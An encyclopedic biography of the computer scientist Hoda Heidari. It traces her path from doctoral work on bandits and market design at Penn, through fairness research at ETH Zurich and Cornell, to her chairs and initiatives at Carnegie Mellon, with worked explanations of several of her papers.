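# Hoda Heidari: academic career from the University of Pennsylvania to Carnegie Mellon

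## Doctoral training at the University of Pennsylvania, 2011 to 2017

Hoda Heidari is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. She studies the ethical and social side of artificial intelligence, in particular whether decisions that algorithms make or advise treat people fairly, and how institutions should test and govern the systems behind them. She came to those questions from theoretical computer science and the economics of online markets. Her posts so far:

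- 2011 to 2017: doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in Philadelphia.
- About 2017 to 2019: postdoctoral fellow at ETH Zurich, with Andreas Krause.
- From about 2019: postdoctoral associate at Cornell University, with Jon Kleinberg, Solon Barocas and Karen Levy.
- By February 2021: assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon, where she is now the K&L Gates Career Development Assistant Professor in Ethics and Computational Technologies.

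The dates of her moves between Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon are inferred. The curriculum vitae of Jadbabaie, one of her two doctoral supervisors, lists her as his student from 2011 to 2017 and as a postdoctoral scholar at Cornell by the end of 2019. A biography from her Cornell period, the University of Illinois' *Hoda Heidari*, says she spent two years at ETH Zurich in between. The earliest dated evidence of her at Carnegie Mellon is a university news item of 16 February 2021, reproduced by the expert directory ExpertFile, in which she is already an assistant professor.

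Heidari earned a B.Sc. in computer engineering from Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hoda Heidari*. At Penn she took a Ph.D. in computer and information science under Michael Kearns, who works on the theory of machine learning, and Ali Jadbabaie, a fellow Sharif graduate who works on networks and control. During her Ph.D. she also earned an M.Sc. in statistics from Wharton, Penn's business school.

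Heidari's dissertation was *Essays In Algorithmic Market Design Under Social Constraints* (2017). The "social constraints" are the legal, ethical and strategic considerations involved in designing automated platforms for people and organisations. She narrowed these to three problems, each set in a particular online market: fairness, learning from repeated trials, and competition for market share.

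The papers she published as a student, listed on dblp's *Hoda Heidari* page, cover similar topics. In 2013 she and Kearns wrote about how to organise a crowdsourced workforce. Two 2014 papers deal with contagion, one of them with rivals competing to spread through a network. In 2015 she and three co-authors worked on prediction markets, where people trade on the outcomes of future events, and on how to combine automated market makers with ordinary limit orders. A 2016 paper on pricing deals with a seller who learns from experience and keeps regret low.

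### Workers who improve and workers who tire

Regret is also the subject of *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, a 2016 paper Heidari wrote with Kearns and Aaron Roth, another Penn computer scientist. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision maker chooses repeatedly among options (the "arms", after the levers of slot machines) without knowing their rewards in advance, and learns from the rewards it receives. Most earlier work either assumed that the rewards follow a statistical law or let an adversary set them. The 2016 paper studies a case that fits neither assumption, in which the arms are workers on a crowdsourcing site. Someone who traces neurons in brain images gets better with practice, while someone who transcribes licence plates is good at it from the start and then gets bored. The platform doesn't know in advance how fast workers will improve or lose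 interest.

The model has n arms and T trials. Arm k gives a reward of f_k(m), between 0 and 1, on its m-th pull, and pulling other arms does not change its next reward. The total reward therefore depends only on how many times the decision maker pulls each arm.

Regret measures the gap between what an algorithm earns and what a benchmark would have earned. External regret, the usual measure, compares the algorithm with the best single arm on the sequence of rewards that the algorithm's own choices produced. Policy regret compares it with the best sequence of choices the decision maker could have made, accounting for how each choice changes later rewards.

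The paper's example shows the difference, here with T = 100. Arm 1 gives a reward of i/100 on its i-th pull, so 100 pulls give 0.01 + 0.02 + … + 1 = 50.5. Arm 2 always gives 0.1, or 10 in total. If an algorithm always pulls arm 2, its external regret is zero, because arm 1 has never been pulled and would have given only 0.01 at any step. Its policy regret is 50.5 − 10 = 40.5. The algorithm could have found the better arm while losing little reward, since arm 1 gives less than arm 2 only on its first nine pulls, by a total of 0.45. Yet standard algorithms with guarantees on external regret, such as EXP3, can fail on adapted versions of this example.

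When all rewards rise, the best plan is to pick one arm and stay with it for all T trials. If a plan split its pulls between two arms, moving them all to the one that ended higher would never reduce the total reward. The difficulty is finding the best arm before too many trials have passed. To do this, Heidari and her co-authors also need to assume that the curves are concave, meaning that each further pull adds no more improvement than the one before. They cite laboratory studies of human learning to support this assumption.

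After t pulls of an arm, concavity makes it possible to bound the arm's future rewards from above and below. F(t) is the arm's total reward so far, and f(t) is its latest reward.

- The pessimistic estimate supposes that improvement stops now. The arm's total would then be F(t) + (T − t)·f(t).
- The optimistic estimate supposes that the arm goes on improving by its latest increment, f(t) − f(t − 1), on every remaining pull until it reaches the ceiling of 1.

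An arm's true total must lie between its optimistic and pessimistic estimates. In each round, the algorithm pulls every remaining arm once, updates both estimates, and drops any arm whose optimistic estimate has fallen below another arm's pessimistic estimate. Once only one arm is left, the algorithm uses it for the rest of the trials.

The algorithm works quickly on the example above. Arm 2's reward never changes, so both its estimates stay at 10. Arm 1's pessimistic estimate after t pulls is t(201 − t)/200, which is 9.55 after ten pulls and 10.45 after eleven. The algorithm then drops arm 2, which it has pulled eleven times, and gives the other 89 pulls to arm 1. The total reward is 41.15, and the policy regret is 9.35 instead of 40.5.

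This count of eleven, τ(T) in the paper's notation, is the number of times each arm must be pulled before the best arm's pessimistic estimate exceeds the optimistic estimate of every other arm. No inferior arm remains after τ(T) rounds, there are at most n such arms, and each wasted pull adds at most 1 to the regret. Policy regret is therefore at most n·τ(T), which is 22 in the example.

Heidari and colleagues construct a hard case to prove that no algorithm can do better in general by more than a constant factor. The rewards of all n arms rise along the same straight line to 0.5, which they reach just before pull τ. After that, one arm, chosen at random, keeps rising to 1, while the other n − 1 stay at 0.5. The arms are identical until then, so an algorithm can only check an arm by pulling it about τ times, and on average it has to check about half of them before it finds the right one.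 Each wrong guess loses an amount of reward proportional to τ, so the total loss is of order n·τ for any algorithm.

This kind of bound is useful only when τ(T) is small, and τ(T) can be large. The paper therefore includes a second theorem, which shows that for any fixed set of increasing, bounded, concave curves, policy regret divided by T goes to zero as T grows. An arm with a lower ceiling than the best one is dropped early enough that it doesn't matter, and an arm with the same ceiling may stay longer but adds little regret per pull. In simulations with two arms and up to 30,000 trials, τ mostly grew much more slowly than T. In one family of curves, it spiked around T = 10,000, where the best arm changes. In another, regret fell where τ peaked because the two arms were by then giving nearly the same reward.

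Falling rewards are easier to handle. With full knowledge of the curves, the best policy is to always pull the arm whose next reward is highest. A platform can see only past rewards, so the algorithm tries every arm once and then always pulls the one that gave the highest reward on its latest pull. It assigns each worker at most one task too many before the drop becomes visible, so policy regret is at most n, the number of arms, however long the process runs. This bound is also the best possible up to a constant factor. If n − 1 arms give 1 on the first pull and nothing afterwards, while one arm always gives 1, the first round carries no information, and an algorithm will on average make (n − 1)/2 mistakes, losing a reward of 1 each time. The same greedy rule would work badly for rising rewards, because the best worker may well start with the lowest reward.

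Heidari and colleagues leave open the case of a worker who first learns and then tires, as most workers presumably do, and remark that simply combining the two algorithms won't solve it. Rising curves that aren't concave, such as a skill that takes off only after a slow start, are open as well. The algorithms tolerate only small errors in the observed rewards. In the falling case, an error of up to ε per observation can add εT to the loss, so the loss again grows with T. Heidari returned to policy regret in 2021, in a paper with David Lindner and Krause on the long-term impact of machine-learning decisions.

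### The turn to fairness

By 2017 she was also working on algorithmic fairness, the study of whether decisions made or informed by algorithms treat people and groups justly, and how to measure this. Risk assessment in American criminal justice was then in public dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than White ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were equally accurate for both. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) examined what such claims mean and which of them can be true at the same time. Heidari's co-authors were Shahin Jabbari, Kearns, Roth and Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at Penn. Roth (2025) dates the paper's publication in *Sociological Methods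 & Research* to July 2018, while *Maximal Fairness* (2023) cites the journal's 2021 volume.

The paper's analysis starts from a two-by-two table of forecasts against outcomes. If "failure" means a new arrest for someone on parole, then a is the number of failures the tool correctly forecast, b the failures it missed (false negatives), c the people it wrongly expected to fail (false positives), and d the successes it correctly forecast. One makes a table for each group and compares them.

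| Definition of fairness | What must be equal across groups | In counts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy equality | Share of all forecasts that are right | (a + d)/(a + b + c + d) |
| Statistical parity | Share of people with a forecast of failure | (a + c)/(a + b + c + d) |
| Conditional procedure accuracy equality | Share of actual failures, and of actual successes, that the tool forecast correctly | a/(a + b) and d/(c + d) |
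| Conditional use accuracy equality | Share of failure forecasts, and of success forecasts, that come true | a/(a + c) and d/(b + d) |
| Treatment equality | Ratio of false negatives to false positives | b/c |
| Total fairness | All of the above | |

The third definition requires equal false negative and false positive rates. These rates matter to the person being assessed, who wants to know how likely the tool is to predict reoffending for someone who will not reoffend. The fourth is more relevant to the judge, who sees only the forecast and wants to know how far to trust it. Statistical parity has the well-known defect that one could satisfy it by locking up harmless women until the proportions match those for men. Berk and colleagues leave out the requirement to treat similar individuals similarly because nobody has a satisfactory way to measure similarity, which changes with the units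 of the predictors.

The conflict comes from base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome in question. In an invented example, two groups have 100 members each, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B go on to reoffend. The tool flags 80% of the reoffenders in each group, and 80% of its flags in each group are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
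| Reoffenders missed | 10 | 4 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Non-reoffenders not flagged | 40 | 76 |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and yet a person in group A who would never have reoffended is four times as likely to get one. No bias in the scoring is needed for this. If p is the base rate, s the share of reoffenders flagged and v the share of flags that are correct, the definitions give

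false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × s.

When s and v are the same in both groups, the false positive rate must change with p unless every flag is correct. Flagging 16 of group B's non-reoffenders instead of 4 would raise its false positive rate to 20%, but then only half of that group's flags would be correct.

Berk and colleagues cite a general theorem from 2016 work by Kleinberg and others and by Alexandra Chouldechova: conditional use accuracy equality and equal error rates cannot both hold when base rates differ and perfect prediction is impossible. In criminal justice, base rates nearly always differ and perfect prediction is nearly always impossible. If base rates are equal, even a useless tool that forecasts failure for everyone satisfies most of the definitions.

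The paper gives one real example of how much this matters in practice, from a jurisdiction that was worried about racial bias in release decisions at arraignment. The team used data on 13,396 Black and 6,604 White people to forecast arrests for violent crime within 21 months. They fitted a separate model for each race and tuned the one for Black defendants until a forecast of "no violent arrest" was right about equally often for both groups, at 93% for Black defendants and 94% for White defendants. The error rates still differed widely. Among people with no later arrest for violence, the models had wrongly forecast one for 24% of Black defendants and 2% of White defendants. Among those later arrested for violence, the models had missed 49% of Black defendants and 93% of White defendants.

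These figures call for some caution. The share with no violent arrest was 89% among Black defendants and 94% among White defendants, a fairly modest difference, and the paper suggests that the separate fitting helps explain the size of the gap, since the predictors that mattered differed by race. The 94% score for White defendants is also less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that forecast no violence for any of them would have matched it.

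Berk and colleagues review the available repairs and find a drawback to each. One is to alter the data before fitting, for instance by reweighting cases until the base rates match, but this loses accuracy and makes the same error count for more in one group than in the other. Another is to add a penalty for unfairness to the fitting. A third is to switch some forecasts at random afterwards until the error rates agree, which tends to lower overall accuracy to that of the worst-served group. Equalising also requires choosing a level. If Black offenders serve longer terms than White offenders, equality alone doesn't settle whose terms should change, though someone who thinks the country imprisons too many people has a reason to shorten the longer ones.

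They propose quantifying the trade-off and letting "stakeholders" decide, through law and politics, how many unforeseen crimes a given gain in fairness is worth. Statisticians and computer scientists should supply tools that allow the balance to be adjusted openly. They would use current practice, with all its faults, as the standard of comparison, so that even modest improvements count. This is reasonable, but it leaves open who the stakeholders are and what happens when defendants and prosecutors want different things.

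In June 2017, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) presented an adjustable tool in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*. It adds a penalty for unfairness to an ordinary regression, and the user sets the penalty's weight. According to the criminal justice paper, such penalties usually make the fitting problem non-convex, so a computer may settle on a solution that is only locally best. The new penalties avoid this problem because they are convex, and they cover notions of fairness from the group level down to the individual. Raising the weight step by step shows the best accuracy available at each level of fairness. The team summarised how severe the trade-off was in a single number, the "Price of Fairness", and compared it across six datasets.

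Later work has tried to reduce the trade-off. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) presents its method as a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses, but acknowledges that legal questions remain and that stakeholders may not accept the method.

In 2017, Berk, Heidari and their colleagues did not try to connect their formal definitions with philosophical or legal ideas of fairness, saying they lacked the expertise. Heidari took up the philosophical side soon afterwards in Zurich, with an account of fairness based on people's welfare.

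## Postdoctoral research on fairness at ETH Zurich and Cornell

Heidari spent two years at ETH Zurich's machine learning institute, where she worked with Andreas Krause and helped supervise bachelor's and master's students. Her papers of June 2018 and February 2019 list ETH as her address, so she probably moved to Cornell later in 2019. Jadbabaie's curriculum vitae lists the Cornell post under both law and computer science. She held it for at most about two years.

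At Cornell she worked with Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist who helped prove the 2016 theorem on conflicting fairness definitions, and with Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, who study the ethical and legal aspects of data-driven technology. Heidari and her Cornell colleagues thank the university's research group on Artificial Intelligence, Policy, and Practice in their papers, but this doesn't establish that she was a member.

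In her research statement from this period, on the same University of Illinois page as her biography, she wrote that she wanted to compare and combine algorithmic and human decisions, to find measures of fairness that suit their context with help from stakeholders and domain experts, and to assess the long-term effects of algorithmic decisions on society. In Zurich she worked mostly on measures of fairness.

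### Fairness behind a veil of ignorance

*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) evaluates algorithms by how well off they leave the people they score, whereas most measures of algorithmic fairness check whether people or groups receive equal treatment. The veil comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which someone chooses between social arrangements without knowing which person in them they will be. A developer who follows the proposal compares models as if they were about to become one of the people being scored, with an equal chance of being any of them.

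The calculation starts by giving each person a benefit b, which is larger when the prediction is better than the person's true outcome and smaller when it is worse. For predictions on a scale, b is the prediction minus the true value, plus 1. For yes-or-no predictions, the team's experiments used 0 for someone who wrongly misses the good outcome, 1 for a correct prediction, and 1.5 for someone who wrongly gets the good outcome. The score of a model is then the average over all n people of b raised to a power α:

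W = (b₁^α + b₂^α + … + bₙ^α)/n, with 0 < α < 1.

With a power below 1, each extra unit of benefit adds less to the score than the one before, so the score penalises risk. When α = 0.5, the score W is the average of the square roots of the benefits. Two people with benefits of 1 and 1 score 1.0, while benefits of 0.16 and 2.25 score (0.4 + 1.5)/2 = 0.95, despite their higher mean. The paper's own example has four models and five people, scored here with α = 0.5 again.

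| Model | Benefits | Mean | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1.0 | 1.000 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.996 |

When the means are equal, the score ranks the more equal model higher. W ranks D above A, whereas a measure of equality alone would rank A above D, even though four of the five people do better under D and the fifth loses only 0.02.

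The power formula comes from welfare economics. Economists had proved that a ranking of benefit lists must come from a sum of powers or logarithms if it varies continuously, rises when everyone gains, does not depend on people's names or on anyone whose benefit stays the same, and does not change when all benefits are multiplied by the same number. The formula is also convenient, because a developer can train a model to be as accurate as possible while keeping W above a chosen floor, and for many models a computer can solve that problem exactly. On the COMPAS data and on crime data for American communities, raising the floor reduced inequality between individuals and narrowed racial gaps in error rates, but it also made predictions less accurate.

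The problem is that W is highest when everyone gets the good prediction. For COMPAS, that means predicting that no defendant will reoffend, and W does not count the victims if some do reoffend. Heidari and colleagues intend W to represent only the people being judged, and rely on the accuracy requirement to counter the push toward good predictions for everyone. That is a fair answer, but someone still has to choose the minimum accuracy, and most of the moral judgement lies in that choice.

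The choice of α matters too. With α = 0.5, benefits of 0.16 and 2.56 score the same as 1 and 1, so a large gain for one person can offset a large loss for another. The formulas give priority to the worst-off, as Rawls did, only in the limit as α goes to minus infinity. Values between 0 and 1 are closer to the economist John Harsanyi's utilitarian version of the veil of ignorance.

### Effort and circumstance

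The benefit formula also treats a person's true outcome as what that person deserves. Whether the person does deserve it depends on how the outcome came about, which is the subject of a 2019 paper by Heidari, Krause, Krishna Gummadi and the philosopher Michele Loi. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) borrow a distinction from economic work on equality of opportunity. Circumstance covers everything for which a person is not responsible, such as race or family background, and effort covers everything else, which may include talent as well as hard work. Opportunities are equal when prospects depend on effort alone.

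To apply this to an algorithm, they compare what a person gets, a, with what the person's effort merits, d. The difference, u = a − d, is the advantage the person gets from the algorithm's errors. A fair algorithm gives people with the same d the same chances of each level of u, whichever group they belong to. Familiar measures of fairness then differ only in how they define a and d.

| Measure | What a person merits (d) | What a person gets (a) |
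|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | The prediction |
| Equal error rates ("equality of odds") | The true outcome | The prediction |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | The squared error |
| Equal reliability of forecasts ("predictive value parity") | The prediction | The true outcome |

Among people with the same true outcome, u can differ only if their predictions differ, so equal chances of u mean equal error rates, both false positive and false negative. In lending, this measure assumes that all borrowers who would default are equally responsible for defaulting. If employers discriminate against one group and its members default more often as a result, the measure counts the effects of discrimination as effort. Equal accuracy rests on an even odder assumption, that an error that helps someone is no different from one that hurts.

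Predictive value parity needs a different idea of effort. The Rawlsian version of equal opportunity compares effort in absolute terms, while the economist John Roemer's "luck egalitarian" version compares people's rank within their own group. Suppose years of education count as effort. Of two women, Alice has five years and Anna three, and of two men, Bob has five and Ben seven. The Rawlsian version gives Alice the same prospects as Bob. Roemer's version gives her the same prospects as Ben, because each is the most educated of their sex, and it may place her above Bob.

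With two possible predictions, there are only two ranks, and the rule becomes predictive value parity. It suits cases where people are responsible for a risk regardless of the outcome. For example, the law punishes drunk drivers alike, although only some of them crash.

This gives the conflict between fairness definitions a moral interpretation. Requiring equal error rates assumes that people are responsible for their outcomes, while requiring predictive value parity assumes that they are responsible for their predicted risk. Heidari and colleagues argue that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to want both measures at once. The mathematical conflict remains and a court still has to choose, but it can now argue about responsibility, a question courts are used to.

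The outcome then depends on who separates effort from circumstance. The paper leaves this to stakeholders and domain experts, and mentions Roemer's view that societies should decide it democratically. The framework shows what a choice commits people to, but it does not make the choice easier. For example, a defendant's past arrests reflect both conduct and where the police patrol, and reasonable people will divide the two differently.

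The paper also proposes a new measure, the average utility of the worst-off group. In a test on 1,994 American communities, a method for controlling gaps in prediction errors closed those gaps quickly but left the disadvantaged group with very low utility. The team made up the utility functions for the example, so the result illustrates the danger of using the wrong measure but does not show how large that danger is.

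### Which measure people choose

In a third project from Zurich, *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) asked laypeople which of two algorithms was more discriminatory and why. They ran two experiments on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, each with 100 participants, one about the risk of reoffending and the other about the risk of skin cancer. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, sex and true outcome, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms.

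A program chose each question based on the participant's earlier answers, to distinguish between the four candidate measures as quickly as possible. In simulations, it identified the measure a participant was following in about 20 questions, compared with at least 600 when questions were chosen at random. The team had preregistered predictions that most people would go by error rates in the crime case and by accuracy in the medical one, but both predictions were wrong. These are the shares of participants whom the program matched to a measure with a likelihood above 80%.

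| Measure | Crime | Skin cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Equal share of wrong positive forecasts | 2% | 0% |
| Equal false negative rates | 4% | 0% |
| No clear match | 14% | 24% |

The participants were younger and more liberal than the American population, but this explains little of the result in the crime case, where statistical parity matched the choices of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives. A simpler explanation is that counting predictions is easier than comparing them with outcomes. To test this, the team gave 20 participants a version that calculated all four measures for them. Statistical parity still matched the choices of 17 participants in the crime scenario, but only nine, fewer than half, in the medical one. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless treat both figures as support for their finding.

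In a separate survey, participants chose between algorithms that differed in accuracy and equality. One was right 94% of the time overall, 99% for men and 89% for women, while another was right 86% of the time for both. More people chose accuracy for decisions about skin cancer than about flu, and for decisions about jail time than about bail.

By contrast, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) found in experiments on loans that people tended to prefer "calibrated fairness", under which an applicant's chance of a loan matches their chance of being the best candidate. The study compared ways of treating individuals and did not offer statistical parity between groups as an option, so both findings can be true. *Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (2021) found that the answers depend on whom researchers ask and what they ask about.

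*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) raises the more basic objection that studies of this kind are presented as descriptive but treat human judgement as a "ground truth" for fairness. The objection applies to Srivastava and colleagues, who describe their work as an initial step and not a final verdict, but also argue that the most appropriate measure is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. Their other paper shows a problem with this. When statistical parity is interpreted in terms of effort and circumstance, it implies that people who reoffend and people who don't deserve the same prediction. Presumably few of the participants would have agreed with that. At Carnegie Mellon, Heidari returned to the use of people's preferences in AI.

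At Cornell she studied how people judge policies whose harms and benefits are uncertain. In *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, she, Barocas, Kleinberg and Levy note that expected total harm or benefit often fails to explain which policies societies choose. They draw on probability weighting, the finding from psychology that people misjudge probabilities in systematic ways. If people react to a 1% risk as though it were 5%, for example, exposing 100 people to that risk feels five times as bad as certain harm to one person, even though the expected number of victims is one in both cases.

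Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2022) identify this paper as an Exemplary Applied Modeling Track Paper at EC 2021, a conference on economics and computation. This is the EC award listed on Carnegie Mellon's profile of Heidari.

### Opportunity across generations

The same profile lists a best paper award from the 2021 conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) but doesn't name the paper. The award was almost certainly for her work with Kleinberg on social mobility. *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility (Extended Abstract)* (2022), a version of that paper, gives FAccT 2021 as its source and appeared in a track that another conference reserves for the best papers from its sister conferences.

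*Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) models a society that can offer an opportunity, such as a university place, to a fraction α of each generation. People are born advantaged or disadvantaged, and ability a is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. A person who gets the opportunity succeeds with probability σa if disadvantaged and σa + τ if advantaged, where τ is the head start from family background. In the basic model, a disadvantaged person who succeeds has an advantaged child, and everyone else's child inherits the parent's status.

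A planner who can see everyone's ability decides whom to admit. The planner's only goal is to maximise the total number of successes, with each generation counting γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. The best policy can favour disadvantaged candidates over slightly stronger advantaged ones, even though equality is not part of the goal.

Suppose the last available place could go to a disadvantaged candidate with a 50% chance of success or an advantaged one with a 55% chance. If the disadvantaged candidate succeeds, their family also moves up, and their descendants will make better use of later opportunities. If that benefit is worth w future successes, the disadvantaged candidate is worth 0.5 × (1 + w) and the advantaged one 0.55. The planner should choose the disadvantaged candidate whenever w is above 0.1.

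This preference appears only when the disadvantaged share of the population is above a tipping point, which in the basic model is

1 − (ασ/2τ) × (1 + √(1 + 2γτ/(1 − γ))),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With places for 10% of people and σ = τ = 0.5, the tipping point is 85% when γ is 0.75 and 45% when γ is 0.99, so a planner who cares more about the future begins to favour the disadvantaged much sooner. Below the tipping point, the planner gives every place to the advantaged and nobody moves up. Heidari and Kleinberg also study more complex movement between levels of status, and work out when the preference is temporary and when it persists.

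In this model, affirmative action can raise performance over time, which should interest people who object to it on the grounds that it lowers performance. The result is much less useful to people who support affirmative action as a matter of justice, because a small disadvantaged minority may get nothing. The model also assumes that the planner observes ability perfectly. *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations* (2022) drops that assumption. The university instead observes a signal S = βT + (1 − β)W, a mixture of talent T and wealth W, because families can pay for things like test preparation. A university that admits the applicants with the highest scores therefore partly selects for wealth.

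### Designing a machine to share the work

Heidari kept working with her Cornell colleagues after she left. She wrote *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) with first author Sophie Greenwood of Cornell and her earlier coauthors Levy, Kleinberg and Barocas, who by then listed Microsoft Research as his affiliation. They study how to build a machine to which a person can hand over some decisions without reviewing what it does.

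A person booking flights knows their own plans but not the market, and a booking agent knows the market but not all of the person's plans, so each has to treat some different situations as the same. In the paper's example, the person can distinguish four kinds of situation (the rows), and the machine can distinguish another four (K1 to K4). The entries are the correct actions, and a loss is the average squared distance from them.

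| Person sees | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 | Person's loss | Ordinary machine's loss | Best delegate's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.56 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 78 | 14.22 |
| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 590 | 1,048.89 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 272 | 70 | 3.56 |

An ordinary machine outputs the average of each column. The person keeps row 3, where they make no mistakes, and gives the machine rows 1, 2 and 4, so the pair's average loss is 54.5. But the machine's averages include row 3, which it never handles. If the designer leaves that row out of the averages, the pair's loss falls to 5.33, although the new machine's loss working alone would be about 268, compared with 202 for the old one.

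The designer must decide which rows the machine should handle. Greenwood and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. Efficient methods exist for some broad classes of cases, such as when either side has only a few features that are unavailable to the other.

A designer could also release an ordinary machine, see where people use it, retrain it for those cases and repeat. This process always converges, though sometimes on the wrong division of labour between people and the machine. In simulations with linear problems, the result came close to the best possible one as the number of features grew. A company that wants its machine used as widely as possible may build a much worse one.

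The model assumes that people know when the machine outperforms them and delegate accordingly. Real people like to keep control, and some distrust algorithms or trust them too much. Greenwood and colleagues reply that the model can include such tendencies, for example by having the person delegate only when the machine is better by some margin, but they acknowledge that their results may no longer hold.

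## Appointment, named professorship and roles at Carnegie Mellon

Heidari joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty in 2020, according to WIAReport's *Three Women Who Have Been Appointed to Endowed Chairs*. In early December 2026 she was still an assistant professor there, with no sign of a promotion or a move. Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics in Computational Technologies* and her recent biographies give these current roles:

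- assistant professor in the Machine Learning Department and the Software and Societal Systems Department (S3D), both in the School of Computer Science
- K&L Gates Career Development Professor of Ethics and Computational Technologies
- co-leader, with the philosopher Alex John London, of the K&L Gates Initiative in Ethics and Computational Technologies
- senior personnel at AI-SDM, a research institute on AI for public decisions
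- affiliated faculty at AIMSEC, a research centre on testing AI

### Two home departments

A joint appointment is a faculty post shared between departments. The Machine Learning Department develops and applies methods for computers to learn from data. The Software and Societal Systems Department (S3D) covers software and its effects on society. Its staff work in fields including security, software engineering, game theory and policy, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Christin Named Head of Software and Societal Systems Department*. In 2024 it had 57 core faculty members and two doctoral programmes. Nicolas Christin, who became its head that year, measures activity such as online drug sales to give legislators figures they can use.

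S3D appears under three names in sources about Heidari. The university founded it in 1999 as the Institute for Software Research, and press reports from 2022 reproduced by ExpertFile place her there. Several of her biographies, including the one on Carnegie Mellon's expert page, use "Institute for Software, Systems, and Society" for the same department.

The arrangement also affects who can study with her. In an earlier biography for an MIT event, Heidari told prospective doctoral students to apply through a programme such as Machine Learning, Societal Computing (part of S3D) or Public Policy. At the time, she was advising Rebecca Yu and co-advising Michael Feffer with Zack Lipton of the Machine Learning Department. Feffer later worked with her on red-teaming.

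She has looser ties to several other parts of the university. The list varies between biographies but includes the Human-Computer Interaction Institute, the Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy, the security and privacy institute CyLab, and the Block Center for Technology and Society. She is also a faculty affiliate of the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy & Technology, the university's home for political science and international relations.

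### The K&L Gates chair

A $10 million gift from the law firm K&L Gates in 2016 funds her chair. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *K&L Gates, CMU Create $10 Million Endowment To Study Ethical Issues* (2016), the gift would fund one chair for a senior faculty member and one for a junior faculty member, three doctoral fellowships, an international conference every two years, and a scholarship fund and annual prize for undergraduates.

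Carnegie Mellon gave the senior chair to the roboticist Illah Nourbakhsh and the junior one to Molly Wright Steenson, an associate professor of design who had written a history of AI's influence on architecture (Carnegie Mellon University, 2018). The first conference followed that April. The speakers included Alexandra Chouldechova, then at Carnegie Mellon. Heidari and her Penn colleagues had relied on Chouldechova's theorem on conflicting definitions of fairness a year earlier.

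A "career development" chair is a junior chair that universities use to support people early in their careers. It usually lasts a limited number of years, and the holder keeps their existing rank. Heidari can therefore be both a "Career Development Professor" and an assistant professor, and many pages merge the two titles into "Career Development Assistant Professor". The chair is an honour and comes with money, but it does not give her tenure or make her a full professor.

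On 1 November 2023 Carnegie Mellon University held a ceremony for three new holders of endowed posts: Heidari; London, who received the senior K&L Gates chair; and Brad Myers, director of the Human-Computer Interaction Institute. Heidari was already using her title that summer, so her appointment began before the ceremony. By then she had won a best paper award at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, in addition to her two prizes from 2021.

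London has taught at Carnegie Mellon since 2000 and works mainly on the ethics of medicine and of research with human participants. He and Heidari lead the K&L Gates Initiative, which covers fairness, individual autonomy, the participation of affected people, and governance, and supports doctoral students across the university. Carnegie Mellon's *Meet Our Team of Experts and Honorees* lists four fellows for 2023–24 and three for 2024–25, in fields from public policy to civil engineering. The initiative's recent activities lean towards London's field, with publications from a meeting on clinical trials and an event on AI in medicine in November 2026.

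### The Responsible AI Initiative

In April 2022 Heidari launched the Responsible AI Initiative, a university-wide programme at the Block Center, with her co-leaders Jodi Forlizzi and Rayid Ghani. Forlizzi studies how people interact with computers and how automation affects hospitality work, and Ghani builds AI systems with government agencies and non-profits. At the launch event Ghani said the initiative was "not about developing AI for the sake of AI" but about people and communities, Technical.ly reported.

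Carnegie Mellon University's *Responsible AI Initiative at CMU* describes four lines of work: turning research into policy, working with local communities, teaching, and partnering with outside organisations. An advisory council drew members from most of the university's colleges. The university's *Leadership Team* lists both London and Steenson as members, so past and future holders of the K&L Gates chairs were also involved in the programme.

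Heidari co-led it until 2025, according to a 2026 biography hosted by West Virginia University. Carnegie Mellon's expert page still listed the role as current in December 2026, but that page appears to reuse older text and is less specific than the biography. Ghani also writes that he "was" co-founder and co-lead, although the list of affiliations on the same page still includes the role. Both probably stopped co-leading it at about the same time.

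### Two workshops for NIST

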